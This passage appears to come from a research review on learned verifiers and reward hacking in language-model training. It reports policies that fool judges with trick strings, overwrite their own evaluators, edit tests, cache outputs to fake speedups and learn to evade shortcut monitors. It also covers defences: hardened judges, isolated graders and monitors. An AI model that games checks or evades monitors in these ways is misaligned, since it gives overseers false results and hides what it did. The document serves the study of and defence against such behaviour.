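Developers can train a judge on inputs that have fooled it. Li and colleagues did this with 10,000 examples for each judge. Half were correct answers in varied formats, which the judge had to accept. The other half contained ordinary wrong answers, the strings their search had found, and the same strings inside plausible but wrong solutions. They fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on these examples and left the rest of the model unchanged.

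They then repeated the ten training runs with the hardened 30-billion-parameter judge:

| Measure on competition problems | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of accepted outputs that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Policy's true accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |
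| Runs that ended with very short outputs | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A few extreme runs account for much of the fall in the mean, so the medians better represent a typical run. On the easier dataset, hardening lowered the median from 86 to 17 and the number of collapsed runs from three to zero. Across both datasets, it also cut the number of accepted empty responses from 11,594 to 74. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned something more general than a list of strings to reject. However, even with far fewer false positives, two hardened runs still ended with outputs averaging fewer than 30 words.

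The choice of examples can matter more than their number. For Omni-Judge, the researchers sorted the strings into nine groups by form, trained on selections of different sizes, and tested each hardened judge on strings found with other families of models. Before hardening, at least one test string worked on 30.4% of problems. Training on ten strings spread across the groups cut this to 4.0%, but training on 50 raised it to 99.9%. The larger selection came mostly from two groups, which may have taught the judge too narrow a rule. A second judge with a more balanced collection showed no such effect. Each result comes from one fine-tuning run.

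The hardened judges still had weaknesses that a new search could find. Li and colleagues repeated their search with a different random seed and collected 3,954 strings that the first search had not produced. At least one of these strings worked on 8.75% to 31% of problems, depending on the judge and the method of hardening. For the 30-billion-parameter judge, the figure was 10.25%, compared with 0.42% in the earlier test on unfamiliar strings. These rates are high partly because each judge was tested on thousands of strings per problem, and no policy produces all of them. But they show that the judge was less robust than the first test suggested. A search that used the hardened judges' own outputs found no successful strings, but this probably reflects the limits of that search more than the robustness of the judges.

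According to Gupta and Joshi, only seven studies have tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each with one task or a few models. Another defence in their survey trains the judge to reject responses cut off near the beginning. This reduced the judge's acceptance of simple trick phrases to 0.1%, but its developers tested it only on fixed responses. Nobody in these studies repeated the full cycle, in which a policy trains against the hardened judge, finds a new exploit and supplies examples for the next round of hardening.

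### Why the studies reach different answers

Successful exploits look different when the verifier has a reference answer. Huang's and Li's policies produced symbols, nonsense or nothing at all, which any reader would recognise as wrong. A program could block much of this by requiring a final answer of a plausible form before passing the response to the learned verifier. Liu's policies had to persuade a judge that a response was good, and learned to write text that resembles an argument. A simple filter is less likely to catch such text, and even a prompt describing the strategy did not help the gold judge.

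The policy's strength affects exploitation in two opposite ways. Most problems are hard for a weak policy, and false positives get more reinforcement on hard problems. This may be why the 0.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed so readily into empty responses. A stronger policy depends less on false positives but can write more elaborate deceptions. Huang and colleagues warn that stronger policies might exploit verifiers that held up in their tests, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy shows what this could look like. No study here varied the policy's strength widely while keeping the judge and task fixed.

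The evaluators also differ in how easily a policy could deceive them. In Huang's experiments, GPT-4o had the reference answers, and tests with known answers confirmed the decline it detected. Li and colleagues searched each response for the reference answer, a method that can mark some unusual correct responses wrong but can't mark an empty response correct. Liu's gold judge had neither safeguard. If the researchers had not read the outputs, they might have reported that reasoning judges solve the problem.

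When a verifier is not exploited in training, the run may have ended before the policy produced an output that could fool it. Li's runs lasted 500 steps, and Huang's result for xVerify extends to about step 550. In Liu's experiments, the change to highly effective deception became visible only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

### What reasoning before the verdict protects against

Reasoning helps a judge check mathematics, and it also appears to make a judge of open-ended responses harder to fool with simple tricks, if the judge has learned from good explanations and reasons at length. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, short reasoning and self-taught reasoning gave much less protection.

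A judge's written reasoning protects poorly against responses that influence that reasoning. When the gold judge explained its top score, it repeated the policy's invented rule and concluded from it that the refusal was correct. General-Verifier filled in the answer missing from the response. Both mistakes appear in the written reasoning, which supports the view that a policy can steer a judge through this text. But removing the reasoning does not remove the weakness, since judges without it also failed on open-ended requests at every size and on mathematics in half of the runs.

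Huang and colleagues recommend using rules where they are accurate and backing them up with a discriminative learned verifier where they reject too many correct answers. This recommendation seems sound for short answers with a trusted reference, which is where they tested it. It doesn't carry over to essays or advice, where discriminative judges failed first and training with the best reasoning judges produced a policy that learned to refuse the work.

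## Long agent tasks: tests, judges and monitors together

In most of the training experiments described so far, a policy could affect its reward only through the text it submitted. An agent with a command line may also be able to copy a published fix or edit the tests, so even a well-written test suite can reward an attempt the developer would reject.

### Errors of judgement and errors of access

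A verifier makes an error of judgement when it gives an honest attempt the wrong verdict, for example when a test tries too few inputs or a judge misreads a patch. An error of access occurs when the agent reaches something the developer meant to keep from it, such as the answer, the tests or the reward file. Better tests or a stronger judge reduce errors of judgement, but they can't catch a correct repair that the agent copied. Preventing errors of access requires permissions, isolation or a record of how the agent worked.

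Gupta and Joshi describe two studies in which a policy could overwrite its own evaluator during training. In one, the policy's first attempts failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but later it tried again and succeeded. One small model ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. The policy returned to hacking most readily when ordinary solutions earned little reward. Similarly, in the experiments with mathematics judges, false positives did more damage on hard problems.

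In the other study, six models first trained on recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of these models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped the recorded solutions, two learned to hack, and their true performance stalled. Selecting the recorded solutions by true reward removed the hacking that models learned from them.

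### Closing off the grader

A grader for code usually has to run the agent's program, which gives it a chance to interfere with the grading. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, treated such programs as hostile when they built a benchmark of 69 long coding tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step, and each later step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one.

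Before release, the developers attacked their own graders, and several early versions failed. In one task, a background process changed the recorded reward. In another, a program read the expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases. A third task rewarded faster encryption code, and a program that stored its earlier outputs appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution.

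The graders now rebuild the program from its source files in a separate container. They run it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the reward, and they stop all of its processes before computing the score. Speed tests change the input slightly on every timed call, so stored outputs are useless. These attacks show what the early graders would have accepted, but not how often an agent would try them unprompted.

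For agents that use tools, Gupta and Joshi cite a study of script-based graders in which exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models. Hardening the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged. They class this evidence as an audit rather than a training study. The rates therefore describe behavior the models already had, and training against the same graders could strengthen it.

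### What successful attempts had done

Hardening can't remove every shortcut if the agent needs the internet or the project's files to do its job. *The Verification Horizon* examines this problem in a version of Qwen-Turbo trained on repair tasks from GitHub. The Qwen team deleted later changes from each project's history and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then searched complete trajectories for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour.

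| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
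| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing the test settings or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Only attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution had a clear advantage. They made up about 5% of all successes, which is enough for training to reinforce them. The last five behaviours succeeded less often than average, which the team takes as a sign that its hardening had worked.

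That conclusion is plausible, but the table can't establish it. An agent may start changing tests because it is stuck on a hard task, and attempts that change tests would then have a low success rate even if the change helped. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a shortcut becomes more common if it scores higher than honest attempts at that task. Averages over all tasks don't measure whether it does.

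### A filter before training and a monitor during it

The Qwen team handles the two kinds of error separately. The task-screening agent described earlier checks the tests for errors of judgement before training. It can mark a test suite as consistent with the instruction, too strict or too lenient.

Its best version judged whether the tests fit the instruction with 75.93% precision and 87.23% recall, measured against human labels. If a positive verdict means that the tests fit, about one in four tasks it approved had poorly matched tests, and it rejected about one in eight tasks whose tests did fit. The same version judged the clarity of the instruction with 100% precision and 83.12% recall.

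This version was given the reference patch as well as a few examples. With the examples alone, precision and recall on fit were both 78.72%. A developer with hundreds of thousands of tasks can discard some good ones and still have enough, so the version with higher precision might make the better filter, although the difference is small.

During training, the monitor checks whether the policy gets information it shouldn't have. For each attempt, it logs the commands, network requests, operations on the project's history, files opened or edited, and the final patch. It compares this log with a list of patterns, such as opening the original pull request or looking up the commit that contains the fix. Each pattern specifies what evidence to look for, what information might leak and how to respond. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty on its tokens lowers the reward.

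The monitor's list of shortcuts changes during training. After each interval, the team samples attempts by the current policy, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent inspects them for new shortcuts. If a shortcut recurs, the team adds it to the list, and the next round of training uses the updated monitor.

The team then compared policies trained with and without the monitor. An attempt that passes the tests is a "clean" success if it doesn't trigger the monitor and a "hacked" success if it does. The last column adds clean and hacked successes.

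| Benchmark | Training | Clean successes | Hacked successes | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests only | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| | With monitor | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Tests only | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| | With monitor | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Tests only | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| | With monitor | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
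| Average | Tests only | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| | With monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

The policy trained without the monitor had an average pass rate 7.7 points higher than the one trained with it, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen it. Late in its training, the pass rate stayed high while clean successes fell sharply.

### What counts as a clean success

The same monitor supplies the training penalty and determines which successes count as clean. Training teaches the policy to avoid the patterns on the monitor's list, so a steep fall in measured hacked successes is almost guaranteed. If the policy has replaced a listed shortcut with an unlisted one, the table counts the result as a clean success.

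Updating the list makes this less likely, especially because the reviewing agent prioritizes attempts that passed. But the reviewer is also a model, and although the team compared the task filter with human labels, it did not do the same for the reviewer's findings or the monitor's verdicts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found, in experiments with a small model on short tasks, that policies learned to evade monitors that had been accurate before training.

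The monitor may also be too strict. In one of the paper's examples of test tampering, an agent that was told not to modify the tests created a separate test file to reproduce a bug. Programmers routinely create such files. According to the paper, the file may be harmless but could affect the grading if it stays in the project.

Counting every flagged success as a failure also understates what the policy trained without the monitor could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without shortcuts. Among attempts that did not trigger the monitor, this policy passed about 65%, and the policy trained with the monitor passed about 61%. Clean successes therefore rose mainly because more attempts avoided the listed shortcuts. The two groups of attempts aren't strictly comparable, because a policy may use shortcuts mostly on particular tasks.

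A more independent test would run both policies in an environment where the shortcuts don't work. The Qwen team did something similar in a later experiment on building whole programs, by switching off network access during evaluation. For the monitored repair tasks, it reports only the monitor's count.

### Exact checks combined with a judge

Many agents work on email, calendars and other applications instead of code. Exact comparison works for some of their actions, such as choosing which email to answer, but not for the wording of the reply. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, uses exact checks and a judge to grade agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 applications. It has 800 scenarios written by people and 320 variations on them.

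The writer of each scenario lists the smallest set of environment-changing actions that would complete the task. The verifier compares this list with the changes the agent made. It ignores actions that only read information, so extra searches don't count against the agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to accept Ana's dinner invitation by email and then add the dinner to the calendar. The verifier would proceed as follows:

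1. It counts the tools that changed anything. One email reply and one calendar entry match the author's list, while a second reply would fail the attempt.
2. It checks the exact values. The reply must answer Ana's email, and the calendar entry must have the right date and time.
3. It gives the text of the reply to a language model, along with the user's request and the author's version. The model decides whether the two replies are equivalent.
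4. It checks the order. If the calendar entry depends on the reply, it must come afterwards.
5. For actions with a set delay, it checks the timing, and allows from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late.

The attempt passes only if every action on the author's list has a match.

Froger and colleagues tested this design on 450 human-labelled trajectories. It agreed with the labels in 98% of cases, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. A judge without the exact checks agreed in only 72%, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83, so almost half of the attempts it accepted were wrong.

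The exact checks also make the verifier rigid. An agent that sends the right message through a different messaging application fails. The designers rely on scenario authors to rule out such alternatives by stating the user's preferences clearly. If an author leaves out a preference, a correct attempt gets no reward.

When the researchers used an early version of the verifier for reinforcement learning, the policy found an exploit in the search tasks. Only the final message to the user counts in these tasks, so the grade depends almost entirely on the judge. The policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. In one case, the agent said it could now count the events in the user's calendar, then sent a template full of nested programming instructions instead of the count.

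The researchers added a check of the message's style to every task. They report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further hacking in later runs, but they give no rates for either. The exploit appeared in the tasks where the exact checks covered the least, so a hybrid verifier's average accuracy can hide a group of tasks that the judge grades almost alone.

### Judging a web page by using it

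Web pages need a different combination of tests and judges, because a page can run without errors and still look bad or have buttons that do nothing. The Qwen team first built a judge that uses the source code and screenshots to score each page against a checklist. The checklists for 671 tasks averaged 25.9 items, of which 37.7% concerned function and most of the rest concerned content and appearance.

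This judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.905 depending on the model used as judge. But it agreed with people on only 34.2% to 41.4% of 15,698 individual comparisons between pages. These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how it counts ties. Still, the judge model whose ranking was closer to people's agreed with them less often on individual comparisons, which are more like what a policy learns from than a ranking of models is.

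In training, policies learned to raise their scores from static judges by writing more and more styling and program code. This may have worked because the judge's prompt included the statement that dynamic behaviour "can only be verified via code", since a screenshot can't show whether a form rejects a bad address or a menu opens. A judge that reads code can mistake extra code for extra features, even if none of it works.

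*The Verification Horizon* replaces this with a judge that operates the page. The process has four stages:

1. A program extracts a description of the page's elements, the state of the browser and the keys that the page responds to. The pipeline also turns the user's request into a checklist of critical points and details.
2. A planning model writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling, filling in a form or pressing a key.
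3. A server carries out the actions in a real browser. It records the screen, changes to the page's structure and any error messages.
4. A judge model receives frames from the recording, together with the source code, and scores the page against the checklist.

If a user asks for a sign-up form, the plan might be to enter an invalid address and click submit. The judge can then check whether an error message appeared. A static judge, which only reads the code, would find the validation logic but could not determine whether the page ever ran it.

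The planner writes all its actions in advance because an agent that decides after each step would cost more and could build on its own mistakes. But the planner can't react if a click opens an unexpected window. When the team also gave it the checklist, average scores rose by about 15 points for both models tested, on a rating scale where the median model has 1500. The plans written without the checklist had probably missed some working features.

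Using the interactive judge as the training reward led to higher test scores than using either of two static judges, and code length stayed stable. This result comes from one training run, and the judge still reads the source code, so padding the code could still raise the reward in other runs.

The team also used the judge to pick the best of four attempts as examples for fine-tuning. A partly trained Qwen model improved from 78 to 84 on a human-scored benchmark and from 1509 to 1545 on an automated one. The team compared the fine-tuned model with the model before this fine-tuning, not with one fine-tuned on randomly chosen attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect. The human-scored result is the stronger evidence because the team also uses the interactive judge to score the automated benchmark.

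### Learning from users' reactions

Users of a coding assistant learn whether its work is good, but they rarely score it. They complain, rephrase the request or move on to the next one. The Qwen team collected conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each user message as positive, negative or neutral towards the work before it. The collection has 125,528 conversations and 535,737 labelled rounds.

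Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The labelling model also recorded whether a complaint was fair, and had instructions to choose "neutral" when in doubt. According to its labels, 56.6% of complaints concerned faulty execution and 21.1% a misunderstanding of the request.

The team decided against training a reward model on these labels, because it expected a policy to exploit the gap between such a model and what users want. Instead, it trained the policy on the labelled conversations with a method called Span-KTO. A span S is everything the assistant did in response to one user message. Its implicit reward r(S) is a log-probability ratio like PRIME's, here between the trained model and the original one. With z as a running average of these rewards, the loss is:

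$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S)-z)\big) & \text{if the user approved} \\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(r(S)-z)\big) & \text{if the user objected} \end{cases}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength of the preference, and λ_w and λ_l are weights. With β = 0.01 and both weights at 1, a span that a user objected to has a loss of −σ(−0.5), or about −0.378, if its reward is 50 above the average. If training makes the span less probable until its reward is 50 below the average, the loss falls to about −0.622. The model therefore learns to avoid work that users rejected. For neutral spans, it learns to imitate the text.

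A model trained with Span-KTO solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, while one trained to imitate all the conversations solved 54.2%. On an internal benchmark, they scored 28.1% and 14.8%, respectively. On a benchmark of following instructions in a coding environment, the Span-KTO model scored 67.4%, hardly more than the 67.0% achieved with a simpler method that gives rejected work slightly less weight. The team compared the best checkpoint from each method, and its error bars cover repeated evaluations but not repeated training runs.

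Discarding the rejected attempts, by giving them a weight of zero, produced an average score of 37.2% over three repair benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for plain imitation. A weight of 0.5 gave 35.1% and a weight of 0.8 gave 44.4%. Rejected attempts seem to contain plenty of useful work, although the pattern is irregular and may be partly due to chance.

*The Verification Horizon* describes the user as the verifier in this setup, but a language model decides what each user meant. Most of the evidence that it decides correctly comes from its own labels. It labelled user reactions as negative in 60.8% of rounds in the conversations it classed as failures, compared with 7.6% in those it classed as successes. Both labels come from the same model reading the same conversation, so they would agree even if it had misunderstood the user. The improvement on repair benchmarks is better evidence because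 tests measured it independently. All of this learning took place offline, from recorded conversations, so no policy could influence the users or the labelling model to earn reward.

### An agent that evaluates whole programs

A request to build a complete program from a written description may come with no tests. The description leaves the internal design open, and checking every feature could take hundreds of tests. The Qwen team had another agent check the program. This agent breaks the description into a checklist, examines the program, and returns both the share of items that pass and an overall score.

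The team measured the evaluator on 104 tasks based on existing projects that came with their own tests. For each task, several models wrote programs, and the team kept up to four with different test results. A good evaluator should give the highest score to the program that passes the most tests.

The evaluator failed in several ways, and the team rewrote its instructions to deal with each one. At first it often read the code without running it. When instructed to run tests, it checked individual functions and missed that some programs could not start. In other cases it repaired the program before grading it, relied on tests that the program's author had written, or dismissed failed tests as unimportant. It also wasted its limited context reading files it didn't need.

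The table shows how five versions of the instructions performed with one Qwen model. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the evaluator put every pair of programs in the same order as the tests.

| Version | What the new instructions address | Picked the best program | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judging without running the code | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| 2 | No test of the whole program | 63.9% | 0.420 |
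| 3 | Repairing or defending the program | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| 4 | Reading too much of the code | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| 5 | Long lists of further rules | 59.6% | 0.471 |

Making the rules longer stopped helping after the fourth version. The team suggests that too many instructions overwhelm the model. That would fit the drop from 67.4% to 59.6%, but the rank correlation barely changed, so the last version may have been only a little worse.

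With the fourth version, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of four evaluators. It picked the best program 70.4% of the time and had a rank correlation of 0.579. Without ties, that correlation would mean it ordered about 79% of pairs correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked the best program 54.5% of the time.

The evaluator's standard for acceptable work was low. A score of 8 was supposed to mean that a program passed overall, but the programs Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 or higher averaged only 0.615 on the tests. Those it scored 10 averaged 0.721. DeepSeek's model was much worse at ranking programs, but the ones it accepted averaged nearly the same, at 0.611. An evaluator that is better at choosing between candidates is therefore not necessarily better at deciding whether a program is good enough.

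The team notes that an evaluator used for reinforcement learning would also have to rank attempts consistently and spread out its scores. So far the team has used its evaluator only to select examples for fine-tuning, where the policy can't adapt to the evaluator's mistakes during training.

In that experiment, a smaller Qwen model started at 11.41 on the benchmark. Fine-tuning on 9,139 randomly chosen trajectories raised its score to 21.61, while fine-tuning on the same number of trajectories that the evaluator had scored at least 8 raised it to 23.52. Using all 19,050 trajectories without the evaluator raised it to 24.75. Selection therefore added about two points when the amount of data was fixed, but training for longer on all the trajectories added more.

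### Do training studies of agent verifiers exist?

Gupta and Joshi identified the gap in agent-training research by searching work up to September 2026. Their broader claim that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist" is too strong if taken literally. The Qwen team trained coding agents with and without a monitor and measured the difference. Froger and colleagues saw a policy exploit their verifier during training, then repaired the verifier. The SWE-RM work also compared test rewards with learned rewards for training coding agents.

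The claim is more accurate if it refers to studies of how a verifier's errors change an agent. The survey recommends that researchers measure false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. The Qwen team reports neither rate for its monitor. Froger and colleagues give error rates for a fixed set of trajectories, but not for the training runs in which the exploit appeared. Unlike the arithmetic experiments, neither study varies the verifier's errors while keeping the agent and tasks fixed.

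A direct test would be expensive but simple. Researchers could train the same agent on the same tasks with several versions of a monitor, some of them with known gaps. People who know nothing about the monitor would then audit a sample of the successful attempts. The audit would catch unlisted shortcuts that the monitor missed and show how many flagged attempts were honest.

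## Does learning the verifier remove hand-engineering or move it?

The Qwen team's program evaluator can grade a project that has no tests. But the team revised the evaluator's instructions repeatedly and needed existing test suites to find out which version worked best. Whether this is less hand-engineering depends on which human decisions count as hand-engineering.

A developer who replaces tests with a judge may eliminate the work on individual tasks but take on more work for the whole domain and for each training round. Work on an individual task includes writing a test, recording a reference answer or listing criteria. Work on a domain includes deciding whether a judge of web pages reads the code or clicks the buttons, and what score counts as a pass. In each training round, somebody has to check whether the policy has found an exploit and repair the verifier if it has.

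A verifier can also save labour and still depend on human judgement. An AI developer can reuse the tests in a GitHub pull request with almost no human work, but the decisions of the programmers who wrote the tests still determine which attempts earn a reward.

### The case for removal

Learned verifiers can judge tasks for which nobody has written a grader. Much of this skill comes from general training on text and code, so developers don't have to spell out every requirement, and each additional task needs little human work. By this argument, hand-written graders are the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson."

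Shum and colleagues argue that good unit tests are scarce, so a reward that depends on tests limits the code that developers can use to train coding agents. *The Verification Horizon* adds that researchers rewrite tasks to suit their verifiers and discard tasks that resist automatic grading, so agents practise on work unlike what users ask for. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim in *RLAC*, which is that their method of training a critic to look for errors eliminates the need to list or check every criterion.

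There is good evidence that learned verifiers can judge tasks that have no grader of their own. Zhang and colleagues trained GenRM only on school-level word problems, but using it to choose among 32 candidate solutions raised the share of competition problems solved from 28% to 44.6%. In the Scale AI experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several ready-made models with their panel of stronger judges. GPT-5 and two open-weight OpenAI models agreed with the panel on more than 90% of rubric verdicts in both medicine and science.

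But general training doesn't always provide enough skill. In the same comparison, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of medical verdicts and wrongly credited 37.1% of the criteria. When Liu and colleagues trained a non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on their gold judge's scores, its agreement with that judge rose from 41.7 to 87.8. Part of that gain probably reflects how the model used the 0-to-9 scale, because an 8-billion-parameter version that only had to pick the better of two responses improved less, from 79.8% to 90.0% accuracy. But when the researchers used a Qwen3 model without this training as a reasoning judge, the policy improved very little.

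A learned verifier reduces human work per task if a person would otherwise write every grader. But Chen and colleagues' pipeline already produces test-based graders for software tasks automatically, so a learned verifier would save little human labour on those tasks. It could save much more in medical advice, visual design or research reports, where no comparable supply of tests exists.

### The case for relocation

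A learned verifier's labels, reference answers and criteria usually come from tests, people or a stronger judge. Once a policy starts training against the verifier, developers also have to find and fix the flaws that the policy exploits. According to the relocation argument, the work therefore moves from writing graders to supplying these inputs and maintaining the verifier.

*The Verification Horizon* comes closest to defending this view. According to the Qwen team, people often can't state everything they want until a bad result reveals an omission, so nobody can complete the specification in advance. The team also argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. In its view, no existing verifier is at once easy to run at scale, faithful to what people want and hard to exploit. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly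 hard to exploit but cover little of what people want, while model judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Expert review is faithful and hard to exploit but too slow to use at scale.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that developers should measure a verifier on the policy's own outputs, attack it deliberately and report the results in full. Both sources support the claim that human work continues, but neither reports the hours this takes, so they don't support the claim that the amount of work stays the same.

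The table lists the main inputs that people supplied or chose in five systems. A dash means that the main description of the system does not include that input.

| Input | GenRM | SWE-RM | Judges of Liu and colleagues | Rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues | System in *The Verification Horizon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label source | Known answers, compared by a program | Tests from four task collections | Scores from gpt-oss-120b | — (ready-made judges) | Tests from pull requests; engineers' reactions, labelled by a model |
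| Prompt | Instructions to grade like a mathematics teacher | A request for YES or NO | Scoring rules, with a safeguard against manipulation | A template for checking each criterion | Separate instructions for several judges, including five versions for one evaluator |
| Criteria | The final answer is right | The task's tests pass | Following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness | Weighted rubrics, written by models | Tests, web-page checklists and program descriptions |
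| Filters | Keeps written checks only where most agree with the answer checker | Drops tasks that no attempt solved | Keeps only valid examples | Chooses judges by agreement with the panel | A model screens tasks for unclear instructions and poor tests |
| Known hacks | — | — | Manipulative outputs from early experiments | Three kinds of misreading, identified after training | A list of shortcuts that grows during training |
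| Held-out audit | Problems with known answers | 500 tasks that people had verified | gpt-oss-120b, then people reading outputs | Three stronger models, compared with human graders | Human labels for the task screen; original tests for 104 projects |

People didn't label most of the training attempts one by one in any of these systems, but the labels usually depend on an earlier human decision. GenRM's labels come from comparing each solution with a known answer, either as text or with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Zhang and colleagues knew that this comparison makes mistakes. When a model had written several checks of one solution, they kept those checks only if more than half agreed with the comparison's result. They also chose the questions in the programmed checks for string-manipulation tasks, such as whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob".

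Other choices require a trusted measure of success, even though they don't define it. Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successful to failed trajectories in SWE-RM's training data. With two successes per failure, the calibration error was 0.080 on one policy's attempts and 0.121 on another's. With one success per eight failures, it was more than four times as high on both. The researchers could tune this ratio only because they had 500 tasks with human-verified tests on which to measure the error.

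The known-hacks row is empty for GenRM and SWE-RM. GenRM mainly ranked finished solutions, so no policy could adapt to it, and SWE-RM was used alongside test results to train a policy. Most of the work in this row went into systems whose policies trained against a judge or had access to the internet and the project's files. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, xVerify worked behind a rule-based checker for about 550 steps without an observed exploit, so a short run on an easily checked task may need no repair.

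### Does relocation just mean that machine learning needs data?

According to the relocation argument, a learned verifier still needs human input, and needs it repeatedly because the policy adapts to the verifier. The first claim alone would be trivial, since every machine-learning system needs data.

A policy changes its outputs in whatever direction the verifier rewards, so examples collected before training may soon lack the errors that matter most. By contrast, the human transcripts used to train a speech recogniser can stay useful for years, because its users don't change how they talk to raise its score.

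A later reward can discourage a bad habit that a policy learns from example programs. But if a verifier's labels treat that habit as success, the reward reinforces it, and nothing else in the training loop corrects the mistake unless the developer has a separate standard. So the held-out audits in the table matter even when a verifier needs no new labels.

### Moving work or spreading it

Learning the verifier can reduce the total amount of hand-engineering even when it moves some of that work from writing graders to labeling and auditing. Developers may spend as much time on labels and audits as they would have spent on graders if the verifier serves only a few tasks, but a verifier that serves many lets them spread the same effort over all of them.

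Suppose, using invented figures, that a hand-written grader takes 2 hours per task and a learned verifier takes 4,000 hours in total, including audits. The two approaches take equal time at 2,000 tasks. Hand-written graders take less time below that number, and the learned verifier saves 2 hours on each task above it. At 20,000 tasks, the learned verifier takes 4,000 hours, or 12 minutes per task, instead of 40,000 hours.

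This sum assumes that the developer never has to audit the verifier again. A more general version of the break-even number, n*, is:

$$n^* = \frac{F + mA}{h + mg - \ell}$$

F is the time to build the verifier and audit it for the first policy, m is the number of later, stronger policies, and A is the time for each new audit. Each hand-written grader takes h hours to write and g hours to repair for each later policy. Some learned verifiers also need ℓ hours of work on each task, such as writing a rubric. The table shows how the hypothetical result changes with the assumptions.

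| Hypothetical case | Break-even number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 hours per grader, 4,000 hours for the verifier | 2,000 |
| Each task also needs a rubric that takes half an hour | about 2,667 |
| Five stronger policies follow, each with a new audit of 1,000 hours | 4,500 |
| The same five policies, but each grader also needs 12 minutes of repair per policy | 3,000 |
| A pipeline cuts the human time per grader to 3 minutes, with no later policies | 80,000 |

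New audits raise the break-even point but don't necessarily cancel the saving. With these figures, a 1,000-hour audit makes up for the time it takes if the developer adds at least 500 new tasks for the new policy. It isn't worth the time if the stronger policy trains on the same tasks as before and their graders still work. The last case in the table matters most for coding. Its figure of 80,000 would be lower if it included the time needed to build the pipeline, but it shows how much weaker the argument for a learned verifier becomes when graders already take little time to produce.

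Automation might also make the audits less work. *The Verification Horizon* has a model review attempts for new shortcuts, and Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent in Wang and colleagues' rubric experiments flagged all six hacked runs without access to the judge. They report weaker results for coding agents. A model that compared ten attempts at a time detected artificial hacks with an F1 score of 0.63, up from 0.45, but scored only 0.0 to 0.4 on hacks that depend on the meaning of the code. An automated auditor is another learned verifier, so someone has to find out what it misses.

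Mahmoud and colleagues' audit takes a lot of computation because all three panel models have to check every criterion at each checkpoint. Their warning signal takes less computation, and its correlation with the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but it does not show which fault needs repair.

### Rewards that come from the policy itself

If outside decisions were unnecessary, a policy could grade itself. Researchers have tried this with two rewards that need neither a reference answer nor a separate judge. In majority voting, the policy answers a question many times, and attempts that give the most common answer are rewarded. Self-certainty rewards an attempt according to how confident the policy is in it.

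Majority voting can work well on a small set of problems. Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL, a 2025 majority-voting method, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model's score on the 2024 AIME contest from 12.9 to 40.2. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the majority answers were.

Suppose a policy makes 20 attempts at a problem. Two give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other 17 each give a different wrong answer. The method accepts the two attempts that share the most common answer and rejects the rest. It is right to reject 17 of them, so 85% of its rewards are correct, but the update reinforces only the two accepted attempts, which are both wrong. On hard problems, the training signal can therefore be harmful even when most rewards are accurate.

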